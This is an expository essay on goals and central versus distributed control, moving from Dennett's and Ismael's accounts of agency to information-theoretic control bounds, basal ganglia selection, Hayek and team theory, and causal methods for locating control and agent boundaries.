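The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that there is a sharp difference here. He approaches goals and beliefs through prediction, and in *True Believers* (1981) he distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do.

- **The physical stance** uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. A cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner.
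- **The design stance** assumes that the thing will work as its design intends. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the prediction has to go back to physics.
- **The intentional stance** treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

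The name comes from "intentionality", which Dennett and Haugeland (1987) describe in *Intentionality* as aboutness. A belief about icebergs has this property, and an iceberg doesn't.

We use the intentional stance on one another all day, usually without noticing. Dennett points out that it also works on a chess computer, which won't take your knight if it sees that it would then lose a rook, and on a clam, which keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. It even has some use for lightning. An electrician protecting Dennett's water pump told him that lightning wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one.

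Dennett's early definition, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), required only that talk of beliefs and desires sometimes help us explain and predict what a system does. By 1981 he required the strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to yield many reliable predictions of the system's behaviour, and he held that any system that meets this standard is a believer in the fullest sense. Whether this strategy works on a given system, and so whether the system has beliefs, is an objective question. Astrology, for example, is also a strategy for predicting people, and it fails. But Dennett thinks that only someone who attributes beliefs and desires to a system can pick out the beliefs this strategy reveals.

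Dennett rejects the idea that some systems have real goals while others merely seem to. In a passage that *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes, he treats the question as a pragmatic decision, whatever the object "really" believes. In a later paper, which Ismael quotes, he finds "no theoretically motivated threshold" between literal and as-if cases. To make the point, he often compares people with termite colonies, which also behave as though someone were in charge.

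Ismael agrees that the intentional stance can work on both of her kinds of system, but she disagrees about why it works. Suppose we say that the ship wanted to reach the harbour, found that it was too far east and turned west. Something on the ship stands for the harbour, something else stands for the ship's position, and a comparison between them produced the order to turn. This explanation roughly but truly describes the process that moved the rudder. If we say that the slime mould's cells wanted to meet, we may predict their movements just as well, but no process in the slime mould represents a meeting or selects a way to achieve one.

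A system can have central control even if we find nothing like a captain in it. Ismael says that if we look closely enough at a ship, a government or an army, we will see only small parts responding to what is next to them. The comparison on the map is still a real process, at a larger scale. She gives the same answer to people who find no central office in the brain.

She also has to explain why the map matters, because a system could have a map and ignore it. Ismael thinks Dennett sometimes treats the stories people tell about themselves as this kind of ignored map. On a ship organised this way, the computer would keep an accurate chart, compare routes and announce decisions to the passengers, while separate reflexes moved the rudder. She finds this arrangement odd, since resource-intensive equipment that does nothing seldom evolves. This argument is only moderately strong, because announcements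 can be useful without steering anything. But the case helps clarify her theory, because if someone secretly marked a false position on the map, a self-governing ship would change course, whereas this one would change only its announcements.

### A rival place to draw the line

Others have tried to answer Dennett by looking at the variety of a creature's behaviour. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, contrasts a thermostat with an animal that looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. We gain little by saying that the thermostat closed its switch because it wanted the room to be warmer, since its behaviour has such a simple mechanical explanation. The animal's behaviours are united by being ways of getting food, and they probably share no physical feature that sets them apart from the other things it does. Describing them by their goal therefore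 gives us an understanding that a mechanical description would miss. Bennett calls this a unity condition.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that one theorist's unifying concept may be another's shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. He expects no answer to the question of how flexible a system must be before its goals are real, and he uses engineers to show why. Some engineers adopt whatever design occurs to them, while others have brilliant insight into the reasons for and against each proposal, but he sees only differences of degree between them. He thinks nothing, not even a person, is a perfect intentional system, just as no bearing is perfectly free of friction.

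This reply is a weaker objection to Ismael than to Bennett. She draws her line by what happens between the stimulus and the response, and an unimaginative engineer may plan with a model of the situation just as a brilliant one does. But she needs to answer a similar question about how much a process must do before it counts as a map.

### Sharp or graded

Four ships sail along the same coast. The first turns left whenever its microphone picks up a bell buoy. The second counts the buoys and turns left at the fourth. The third has a list of the buoys and nearby harbours, and uses it to work out how many buoys it still has to pass to reach its destination. The last has a full chart. The ship with the chart has a self-representational loop, and the ship that turns at every bell does not. The ship with the list probably has one too, since its list works like a one-dimensional map. The ship that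 only counts is hard to classify because its count varies with its position, but it stores no facts about the coast that it could use for another voyage.

So the line is blurred, and Ismael doesn't clearly deny this. She writes of systems that employ self-government "in any degree", and in Hoefer's summary of her book, self-organising systems become self-governing "at some point" as they grow more complex. Systems also differ in how much of their behaviour passes through the loop. In an overbearing bureaucracy it may be nearly all, and in an orchestra rather little, since the players don't need to be told how to move their fingers.

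There can be a good theoretical reason for drawing a line even if it is blurred. Systems towards the chart end, unlike those at the other end, can use stored facts in places where they have never been, so Dennett was wrong if he meant that nothing of theoretical interest changes between the two. But if having a map comes in degrees, literally having goals presumably does too, and Ismael's view is then closer to Dennett's than her talk of real and as-if goals suggests. She says herself that in many ways their views do not differ much.

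### Simple agents and guided missiles

Ross's brainless starfish pursues its prey. If it has no central model, Ismael would have to say that it only acts as if it had a goal, because she holds that self-organising systems have no goals of their own. That is hard to accept if her distinction is supposed to define agency, since the goal of catching prey explains the starfish's movements whether or not it has a central model. It is much easier to accept if the distinction only separates two ways of producing behaviour. Even then, the distinction leaves out some systems, such as a thermostat, which has no central model but hardly has enough parts to self-organise.

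Guided missiles raise the opposite worry, that the test is too permissive. Ismael lists missiles that navigate by onboard GPS as self-governing systems. Such a missile calculates its position, compares it with the target's, adjusts its fins and repeats the process. If the wind blows it sideways, it takes a new course at once. It has the loop and the continuous coupling, and anyone who can change the target's coordinates can redirect the whole missile. Yet many people would hesitate to say it literally wants to reach its target.

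One response is to also require that a system form its own goals, as Ismael sometimes says self-governing systems do. A missile whose crew has loaded the coordinates doesn't do that, so if forming goals is essential, the missile shouldn't be on her list. If it isn't essential, we can use her test to identify a system that steers by a model, but not to determine whose goals it is steering towards. She partly accepts this limit, since she calls self-governance at best a precursor of the kind of intentionality people have, which also involves language, culture and perhaps consciousness.

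A system can have central control even if someone else supplied its goal. Shipowners, for example, routinely choose where a ship goes. It may be more useful to require that the system can weigh a goal against other considerations and drop it. In a hurricane, the ship's officers may head for a different port, whereas the missile will keep flying towards its coordinates even if the target left an hour ago. This requirement would exclude the missile, but systems would again meet it to different degrees, because some crews will turn back for a much smaller storm than others.

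Deng and Landsman raise a different doubt about how widely the theory applies. They find the comparison between people and corporations interesting, but say that the book assumes it rather than argues for it, and note that the book doesn't discuss cognitive neuroscience. The ship example can't fill this gap because Ismael stipulated that the ship steers by a map, whereas somebody has to find out whether an animal or a company does.

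## What limits on information flow imply

Limits on communication might let us tell whether an animal or a company has a centre without looking inside it. Nerves take up space and energy, messages arrive late, and no part of a large system can report everything it detects to every other part. Keeping one process informed takes fewer messages than keeping every part informed, which seems to favour a centre. But the central process can never receive more than a fraction of what the parts detect, and this seems to count against having one.

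Three mathematical results put numbers on how much control a given amount of information allows, so we can check how far either argument gets.

### Measuring information

Information theorists measure uncertainty by **entropy**. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely rooms has 3 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. **Mutual information** is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

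I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X|C).

Here H(X|C) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows C.

Mutual information measures how closely two things vary together, whether or not anybody makes good use of the connection. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be on the left or right ward, and a sign at the junction points to one of them. If the sign is always right, it carries 1 bit about where the patient is. If it is wrong one time in ten, it carries 0.53 bits, and if it is wrong half the time, it carries none. A sign that is always wrong also carries 1 bit, because anyone who knows this can walk the other way.

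### Counting responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the **law of requisite variety**, which concerns how many different responses a regulator needs to hold something steady. "Variety" here means the number of distinct states something can be in.

Suppose a gardener wants a greenhouse to be equally warm every morning. The night leaves it at one of nine temperatures, from 0 to 16 degrees in steps of 2, and the heater can add 0, 6 or 12 degrees. With the best setting every time, the greenhouse ends up at 12, 14 or 16 degrees. Nobody can get it down to fewer than three final temperatures. Any one heater setting turns different starting temperatures into different final ones, so two different nights can lead to the same result only if the heater responds differently to them. With three responses, at most three nights can share a result. In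 general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's own slogan for this, "only variety can destroy variety".

Suppose we add a small heater that can supply 0, 2 or 4 degrees. It switches on an hour later and responds only to the temperature the big heater has produced. Every morning now ends at exactly 16 degrees. Together the heaters have nine combinations of settings, the number Ashby's law requires, but no process directs them both. The small heater gets all the information it needs from the air temperature. The law therefore limits what a set of responses can achieve, but it doesn't determine how many controllers produce them.

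Even the required number of responses falls if something passively absorbs part of the disturbance, as thick walls would in the greenhouse. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* criticises Ashby's slogan for this reason, using the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement. These two responses are enough for it to find food and escape poisons in quite complicated surroundings.

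### What feedback adds

Control engineers call a controller **closed-loop** if it uses feedback and **open-loop** if it ignores the current state of the thing it controls. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, worked out how much feedback can improve control.

Their main example is a controller that can either leave a single binary digit alone or flip it. Suppose a caretaker in a basement wants a lamp on the top floor to be off. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy is 1 bit. If he has an "off" button, he can press it without looking, and the uncertainty disappears. But if his only button toggles the lamp, pressing it without looking leaves the entropy at 1 bit. With a camera pointed at the lamp, he can press the button only when the lamp is on, so it always ends up off.

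Let X be the initial state of the lamp and C the state of the controller. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X; C).

ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy that the controller achieves with feedback, and ΔH(open, max) is the most it could achieve without feedback. Each bit that the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. With the "off" button, the open-loop term is 1 bit, so the caretaker needs no camera. With the flipping button, the term is 0, so the caretaker can reduce the entropy only by using information from the camera. If the camera is wrong one time in ten, the lamp will end up on one time in ten, and its entropy will have fallen by 0.53 bits, which equals the information that the camera supplied. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* contains an earlier proof of the bound.

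A controller can also waste information. Suppose a cart should stand at the zero mark on a rail, and its sensor adds random errors with the same bell-shaped spread as the cart's own deviations. The reading then contains half a bit of information about the cart's position. If the controller moves the cart back by the full reading, the sensor's error replaces the original deviation, and the spread stays the same. If it moves the cart back by half the reading, the uncertainty in the cart's position falls by the full half bit.

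The bound also concerns only how predictable the caretaker can make the result, not whether it is the one he wants. A camera that always shows the opposite of the truth would let him remove the full bit of uncertainty, but if he trusted it, the lamp would be on every night.

Touchette and Lloyd's C can stand for the joint state of many devices as well as the state of one, although they merge the sensor and the actuator into a single device to simplify the analysis. If a hundred caretakers each watch one lamp, C is the list of their hundred states, and together they use 100 bits to remove 100 bits of uncertainty. One head caretaker would need the same 100 bits and a line that could carry them all to the basement. Similar limits apply in systems where nobody would expect a central controller. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions work that uses information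 theory to derive limits on how well a cell can control fluctuations in its numbers of molecules, given how many signalling events take place.

### How many bits it takes to balance a pole

A lamp stays as it is until someone presses the button, but many systems change without any input. If a pole balanced on a robot's hand starts to lean, it leans further, so the controller has to get information about the error faster than the error grows.

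Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, describe such a system by the equation

X(n+1) = a·X(n) + Z(n) − U(n).

X(n) is the error at step n, a is the factor by which the error grows at each step without correction, Z(n) is a random disturbance, and U(n) is the correction. At each step the controller receives one of M possible messages, and it has no other information about X.

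Suppose the pole's displacement quadruples every step, so that a = 4, and draughts add up to 1 millimetre in either direction. A camera sees the pole perfectly but can send the motor only one of M messages. Let L be the width of the range in which, as far as the messages show, the pole might be. During a step this range would stretch to 4L. The message picks out one of M equal slices of it, and the motor moves the middle of that slice back to upright. This leaves a range of 4L/M, to which the draughts add 2 millimetres:

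L(new) = 4L/M + 2.

- With three messages, the range grows by at least a third every step and the pole soon falls.
- With four messages, which is 2 bits, the range grows by 2 millimetres every step. The pole falls later, but nothing in this scheme stops the growth.
- With five messages, about 2.3 bits, the range shrinks by a fifth before the draughts widen it again. It settles at 10 millimetres, so the pole stays within 5 millimetres of upright.

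The **data-rate theorem** generalises this. To contain an error that grows by a factor a each step, a controller needs more than log₂ a bits per step, so a factor of four requires more than 2 bits. If the number of possible messages is the same at every step, the smallest whole number above a is necessary and sufficient. If that number can vary between steps, the average rate can be as close to log₂ a bits per step as we like.

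Kostina and colleagues showed that the smallest whole number above a is still enough when the random disturbances have no maximum size, as long as very large ones are rare enough. A fixed set of slices would fail because a gust would eventually push the pole outside all of them. In their scheme, some messages, sent on a fixed schedule, report only whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the error again. When the error grows by less than a factor of two, one bit per step is enough for both correcting the error and checking its range.

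When a linear system without noise is unstable in several ways at once, the minimum rate is the sum of the logarithms of all the growth factors above one, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each unstable component needs its own reliable stream of messages. A robot balancing two poles, one whose error quadruples each step and one whose error doubles, needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. It could send them all to one controller, or more than 2 bits to one pole's controller and more than 1 to the other's. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes that researchers have extended the theorem to several nodes that share channels.

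The three results establish how many responses or bits a job needs in total, but separate controllers can often supply that total between them. So the results don't show that limited information implies a single controller. An argument for a central controller needs a further premise about what the parts have in common.

### Rival claims on one body

The usual further premise is that the parts share their effectors. In *The behavioural final common path* (1975), David McFarland and Richard Sibly, who studied animal decision-making, started by assuming that we can sort an animal's behaviour into mutually exclusive classes. A rat has only one set of legs, so it can't run towards cheese and away from a cat beside the cheese at the same time. If hunger and fear both produce commands for the legs, something has to determine which command moves them.

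In *The Descent of Preferences* (2021), the philosopher David Spurrett uses a related idea to explain why preferences might have evolved. An animal that can do many things, but only a few at a time, has to allocate its limited capacities. Spurrett argues that it can do this efficiently by having states that represent the expected value of each available action.

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this the selection problem. They list what a good solution would do:

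- A rival with a slight advantage should win quickly and completely.
- The losers should not distort the winner's movement.
- The animal shouldn't dither, as it would if a few mouthfuls of food made it just thirsty enough to walk to the water and a few sips made it just hungry enough to walk back.
- An urgent threat should still be able to interrupt whatever the animal is doing.

They allow that some of the things a body does don't compete with each other, such as walking and chewing gum. But separate selections for separate muscles could combine badly, as when someone walks forwards while looking backwards. They therefore think at least one higher level has to favour sensible combinations.

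One argument for a central selector is that it can require fewer connections. If each of n rivals has to inhibit every other one directly, the system needs n(n − 1) connections. If each rival has one connection to a central selector and one back from it, the system needs 2n. The comparison goes back to McFarland and to later work by Snaith and Holland. With 20 rivals, the first system needs 380 connections and the second needs 40. Adding another rival takes 40 new connections in the first system and two in the second. The selector saves connections only when there are more than three rivals. With three, both designs need six connections, and with two, the selector needs more.

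Redgrave and colleagues also argue that a separate selection device makes a system more modular, because evolution or an engineer can improve the device without disturbing the circuits that control particular movements. When selection emerges from those circuits instead, a change to the way an animal chews might also affect when it runs away.

### A selector in the vertebrate brain

They propose that vertebrates have such a device in the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain. It would work like this:

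1. Several systems in the brain each prepare a command. Each has a direct route to the circuits that produce movement, and a branch of that route carries a signal to the basal ganglia.
2. The signals compete on urgency. The overall intensity of firing might provide the common scale on which the basal ganglia compare a need for water with a need to escape.
3. The output cells of the basal ganglia normally fire all the time, and this holds the routes to movement shut. For the winner the firing drops and the route opens. For the losers it continues or grows stronger.

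So the basal ganglia act more like brakes than like an accelerator. Experiments with rats give this some support. When researchers used drugs that, in effect, left one of these brakes permanently off, the rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and trying to bite it, and they didn't seem to get used to repeated touches. Rats that have lost their cortex still eat, groom, mate and defend themselves, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours.

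The evidence is consistent with the basal ganglia acting as a selector, but does not prove that they do. In 1999 nobody had identified the exact connections that would make one signal win over the others, and Redgrave and colleagues call their proposals "broad-brush". They also think that selection happens throughout the brain, much of it without a central device, and that the basal ganglia resolve only conflicts between systems that lie far apart. In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues still give the basal ganglia an important role in settling conflicts between movements, and say that they need a suitable background level of the chemical messenger dopamine to work well.

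If the proposal is right, the centre does little. The rats with a brake off could still coordinate head and mouth to bite a moving object, which suggests that other circuits handle this coordination. The selector would need to receive little more than the urgency of each command, and identifying the winner among 20 commands takes about 4.3 bits. Such a centre holds much less information than the map on Ismael's ship. It is like a person who decides who speaks next at a meeting but has no say in what they say. A shortage of wiring may be a good reason to have a central selector, but it is not a reason to have a central model of the world.

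### Settlement without a selector

When two circuits control the same muscles, something has to determine which one acts, and mutual inhibition can do this without a separate selector. Suppose one circuit in an animal drives eating and another drives drinking. The activity of each moves towards the strength of its own need minus twice the activity of the other, and never falls below zero. If hunger is 10 and thirst is 8, and both circuits start from rest, eating rises a little faster and pushes drinking down. Drinking then inhibits eating less, so eating rises further, until eating reaches 10 and drinking falls to 0.

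This little circuit meets most of the requirements on Redgrave and colleagues' list, even though no part of it compares the two needs and chooses between them. A small difference in need is enough to reduce the losing behavior's activity to zero, so it can't distort the movement. The circuit also doesn't dither. When eating reduces the animal's hunger from 10 to 7, its thirst, at 8, is stronger, but eating still suppresses drinking because 8 − 2 × 7 is negative. Drinking starts only when hunger drops below 4.

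Drivers do something similar at a roundabout. Two cars can't occupy the same piece of road, so the drivers' needs conflict, just as hunger and thirst do. They resolve the conflict without a police officer directing them, because each driver gives way to traffic already on the roundabout.

The wiring comparison is still a reason to avoid distributed control on a large scale, but a central selector may not reduce the number of connections. A selector with 20 inputs still has to find the strongest. If it does so by mutual inhibition, it needs the same 380 connections internally, and the whole system has 420. The 380 connections are shorter, though, because they cross a small structure instead of the whole brain. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia do contain circuits of this type. If so, the brain's central selector itself works by distributed control.

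Other circuits without a selector need fewer connections. All 20 rivals could excite one shared cell that inhibits them all equally. If each rival also excites itself, the strongest can survive the inhibition while the others fall silent, and the circuit needs only 60 connections. Like a centre, the shared cell receives signals from all the rivals and sends one back to all of them. But it arguably doesn't direct them, because that signal is the same for every rival and doesn't single out a winner.

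### What a centre can't learn in time

Economists have made the best-known case against central control. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers. A planning office could collect statistics on shipping, but they wouldn't show that one ship has room for 40 crates until four o'clock. By the time the office had learned about the space and decided how to fill it, the ship would have left.

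Hayek thought that people acting on local knowledge still needed some information about the rest of the economy. If tin becomes scarce, people who use it should use less, wherever they are. He pointed out that a higher price is enough to make them do so, and that they needn't know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The argument for distributed systems therefore still assumes communication, but in a market the messages can be very short, while a planner who had to receive all the reasons would need very long ones.

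In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner gave economists a way to calculate when a centre is worth having. They define a team as a group whose members want the same thing but have different information and make different decisions. This definition excludes conflicts of interest and leaves only the problem of who should know what.

A small example of this type has a bakery with two branches. Let m₁ and m₂ be how far demand at each branch is above or below normal this morning, and let a₁ and a₂ be how far each branch raises or lowers its output. The bakery's gain is

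2a₁m₁ + 2a₂m₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂.

The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how much the branches interfere with each other, perhaps because they share a delivery van. Suppose m₁ and m₂ are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If each manager knows only her own demand, her best rule is to set a equal to m, and the average gain is 2. A head office that knows both demands can achieve an average gain of 2/(1 − q²).

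Head office raises the average gain from 2 to only 2.02 when q = 0.1, to 2.67 when q = 0.5, and to more than 10 when q = 0.9. If collecting the figures and sending out orders costs 0.1 a morning, the bakery with q = 0.1 should leave its managers alone and the other two should pay for a head office. The managers know equally little about each other's branches in all three cases, but the bakeries differ in how much each manager's decision changes the value of the other's.

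Herbert Simon thought that weak connections of this sort are common. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) he called a system **nearly decomposable** if the parts within each subsystem affect one another much more strongly than the subsystems affect one another. He pictured a building whose rooms contain cubicles with thin partitions. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take much longer to even out. We can study one room over an hour and mostly ignore the others. Over several days the rooms affect one another, but we need little more than each room's average temperature to study them.

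In a system like Simon's building, subsystems can make fast internal decisions themselves with little loss, and a centre that handles only the slow interactions between them can manage with a few averages. This is a reason to have a centre that receives little information and acts rarely, even where a centre that ran everything would be unworkable.

### A reflex against a better-informed planner

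Hayek's ship sails before the office can act, and the body has the same trouble on a much shorter timescale. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, calculated what delay and a shortage of bits cost a mountain biker who is trying to stay on a trail. In their model an error neither grows nor shrinks by itself. Each step adds a disturbance and a correction:

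x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) + u(t).

Let T be the controller's delay minus any advance warning of the disturbance, in steps, and let R be the number of bits it can use per step. If we measure errors in units of the largest possible disturbance per step, the worst error is at least

max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1).

The first term is the penalty for delay, and the second is the penalty for imprecision. Adding bits rapidly shrinks the second term but does not reduce the first.

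Suppose a step lasts 10 milliseconds and bumps can push the front wheel up to 1 millimetre sideways in each step, without warning. A local reflex has a delay of 10 milliseconds but can use only 2 bits of information per step. A central planner can use 10 bits per step but has a delay of 100 milliseconds.

| | Delay (steps) | Bits per step | Smallest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33 mm |
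| Planner | 10 | 10 | 10 + 1/1023 ≈ 10.00 mm |

The reflex does more than seven times better, although the planner has much better information. Even perfect information would not solve the planner's problem, because ten pushes can add up before its first correction arrives.

If the rider can see a rock coming, the planner's disadvantage shrinks. With 80 milliseconds of warning, the planner's limit is still about 2 millimetres, but with 90 it falls to about 1 millimetre, which is better than the reflex. With 100 milliseconds or more, it falls to about a thousandth of a millimetre. So although the reflex is better for bumps that the rider can only feel, the planner may be better for bends that the rider can see.

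The two delays are close to real ones. Nakahira and colleagues give about 10 milliseconds for the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves, and about 100 for the loop through the visual cortex that follows a moving object. The faster reflex uses the nerve from the balance organs, which has about 20,000 fairly thick fibres that carry signals quickly, while the optic nerve has about a million thin ones. You can see the difference by keeping your head still and waving a hand from side to side. The hand starts to blur at one or two cycles a second. If you keep the hand still and shake your head instead, the hand stays sharp at much higher speeds.

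Nakahira and colleagues also had people use a steering wheel to follow a trail on a screen. Sometimes the trail curved, sometimes a motor jolted the wheel to imitate bumps, and sometimes both happened. The error with both was roughly the sum of the errors with each alone, as we would expect if one layer dealt with bumps and another with the trail. The support for separate layers is moderate, because the correlation between the sum and the combined error was 0.57, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. A second experiment, on delay and accuracy, reports averages for only four people.

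*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) adapts this work and finds that, within the simplified model, the optimal design combines a slow but accurate planning layer with a fast but inaccurate reflex layer. The layers in a real animal are less separate than those in the model. The eye reflex works without instructions from the slower circuits, but those circuits adjust its strength, which is how it adapts to new glasses. A centre can therefore influence a reflex that is too fast for it to command by changing how the reflex will respond next time.

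### When each design does better

A centre is most useful when one part's best action depends heavily on what the others are doing, as in the bakery with q = 0.9. It is also more useful when many distant rivals compete for the same effectors, and when a few numbers can summarise each part's report. Changes in the situation must be slow compared with the time messages take, or come with enough warning. Long voyages meet this last condition rather well. A ship takes hours to reach a reef that has been on the chart for years, so the officers have time to wait for every reading.

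Distributed control does better than central control when the parts hardly affect one another, when disturbances arrive suddenly, or when the relevant details would take too long to describe. It also helps when messages are likely to be lost, because a leg that adjusts to the ground through its own circuits can keep doing so after its connection to the brain fails.

Easier communication doesn't in general favour either central or distributed control. A telephone lets head office give branch managers more orders, but it also lets the managers ring each other without involving head office.

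Real systems often meet both sets of conditions, at different timescales. A rat has to make one decision for its whole body about whether to eat or flee, but it has to adjust the pressure under each paw separately with every step. We should therefore expect many animals to combine a centre for some decisions with local control for others. But we can't infer a system's actual arrangement from the conditions. Evolution modifies what is already there and may never reach the most efficient design, and a company may keep a head office for years after it has stopped being worth the cost.

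## How to find where control sits and which parts belong to the agent

To test whether a system has a centre, we need to find out what moves its effectors, and we can't do that just by watching them. For example, two toy robots might each have a chip in the chest and raise or lower both arms once a second. In the coin robot, the chip produces a random bit and sends it to both arms. In the radio robot, the chip only runs a light, and each arm has its own receiver and copies a random bit from a mast across the road.

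In both robots, each arm is up half the time, so its position has an entropy of 1 bit. Anyone who sees one arm also knows where the other is:

I(left; right) = H(left) − H(left | right) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The two robots also match in everything else an observer could calculate from their arms, so an observer cannot tell which robot has the hub, however long they watch. But if an experimenter disables both chips, the coin robot's arms stop moving and the mutual information between them falls to zero, while the radio robot's arms keep moving as before.

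Recording the chips and the mast as well might not be enough to tell the two robots apart. Suppose the radio robot's light also copies the broadcast, and the coin robot's chip takes its bit from the mast and passes it on to the arms. Now the mast, the chip and the arms agree every second in both robots. Disabling the chips would still distinguish the robots, because only the coin robot's arms get their bit through the chip.

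Disabling a part is a crude test, though. Removing the coin robot's battery would also stop both arms, but the battery isn't a centre of control. Setting the chip to chosen values is a better test. If the arms go up whenever the experimenter sets the chip to 1 and down whenever she sets it to 0, the chip directs them. She also needs to check for backups, because if a second chip takes over when the first fails, disabling either one alone will change nothing.

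Even then, she has shown only that the chip directs the arms. Central control also requires the centre to gather information from the parts, so she has to intervene on the arms too, perhaps by holding one down to see whether the chip's output changes. The coin robot fails this test, since its chip would keep sending random bits even if both arms fell off. A system that passed both tests would have the two-way influence that Ismael requires of self-governing systems.

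### Tracing an action to its causes

Real systems have many more parts than these robots, and the parts that matter may change from one moment to the next. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, developed a way to trace single actions back through small networks. They simulated creatures with up to eight on-or-off nodes: two sensors, two motors, and up to four hidden nodes in between that could store information. Blocks fell diagonally, and the creature moved left or right to catch blocks one unit wide and dodge blocks three units wide. In a second version of the task, the creatures had only one sensor. In a third, they had both sensors but faced four sizes of block. For each version, 50 populations evolved separately for 30,000 generations.

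The method uses a measure of causal strength that Albantakis and colleagues published in 2019. For the state of a single motor, it comes down to

α = log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)].

Here y is the motor's state, and x is the state of some other nodes one step earlier. The probabilities come from considering every possible earlier state of the network, not just those that occurred during the creature's life.

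Suppose a motor switches on if a sensor, a hidden node or both were on a moment ago. The sensor is on in two of the three combinations that switch the motor on, so finding the motor on raises the probability that the sensor was on from 1/2 to 2/3. This gives the sensor a causal strength of log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. If the motor instead needs both nodes to be on, finding it on raises the probability that both were on from 1/4 to 1, so together they have a causal strength of 2 bits.

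After finding the nodes that caused an action, Juel and colleagues looked for the causes of those nodes' states, repeating this for up to 15 steps or until only sensors remained. Hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the causal strength in creatures with one sensor than in creatures with two sensors doing the same task. This makes sense, because a creature that senses less at any one moment has to rely more on memory. The creatures that sorted four sizes of block also had longer chains of causes, but the hidden nodes' share was no larger. The one-sensor result covers only the 11 of 50 populations that reached a success rate of 80 per cent.

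A wiring diagram would not have been enough to find these causes. In one creature, a sensor connected to both motors helped cause a move to the right at step 32 but played no part in causing the same move at step 15.

The method shows how much of an action's cause lies inside the system, but it does not detect a centre. If each motor had its own hidden node and the two nodes were unconnected, every cause might be internal even though no process directed the whole. An internal cause also doesn't have to be anything like a decision. The coin robot's movements all come from inside it, but nothing in the robot controls which bit the chip produces. Babcock and McShea similarly point out that the hand of someone rolling dice determines how the dice land, although the person has no control over the numbers.

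Juel and colleagues also knew each creature's boundaries in advance because they had built it. They suggest that a stricter definition would require an agent to maintain its own causal borders as well as act from within them.

### Finding the border

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to find agents in a system without drawing their borders first. He starts with a Markov chain, which is a set of variables that change step by step, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. It seems natural to call the glider a thing, although the rules only describe cells.

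Biehl defines an agent as an entity that perceives, acts and pursues goals. He formally defines entities, perception and action, but not the pursuit of goals. His test for an entity is that every part must make every other part more probable. Living things seem to fit this, since the front half of a cow rarely occurs without the back half.

To apply the test, we cut a pattern x into pieces x₁ to x_k and calculate

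log₂ [p(x) / (p(x₁) · … · p(x_k))].

The pattern counts as an entity if the result is positive for every possible way of cutting it up. One of Biehl's test systems has two independent variables that never change, like two lamps that somebody switches on or leaves off at random before locking the room. The pattern "lamp A is on at noon and at one o'clock" has a probability of 1/2, as does each of its halves. The result is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit, so the lamp's history counts as an entity. The pattern "lamps A and B are both on at noon" has a probability of 1/4, which equals the product of its halves' probabilities. The result is 0 bits, so the two lamps are not one entity.

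Biehl's patterns extend over time because snapshots can leave identity unclear. If two gliders collide and one comes out, we cannot tell which glider it is by looking for things separately at each step. However, his approach requires a lot of computation. A pattern with only ten parts can be cut up in more than 100,000 ways, and he says the calculation is not feasible for large systems without major approximations.

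Biehl points out that soap bubbles also pass his test, so passing it isn't enough for agency. The test doesn't find a centre of control, because it identifies parts that go together regardless of which one controls the others. The pattern "both arms are up" scores 1 bit in both the coin robot and the radio robot. If we add the mast to the radio robot's pattern, the score stays positive however we divide the pattern, so the mast and the arms form an entity with a road running through it.

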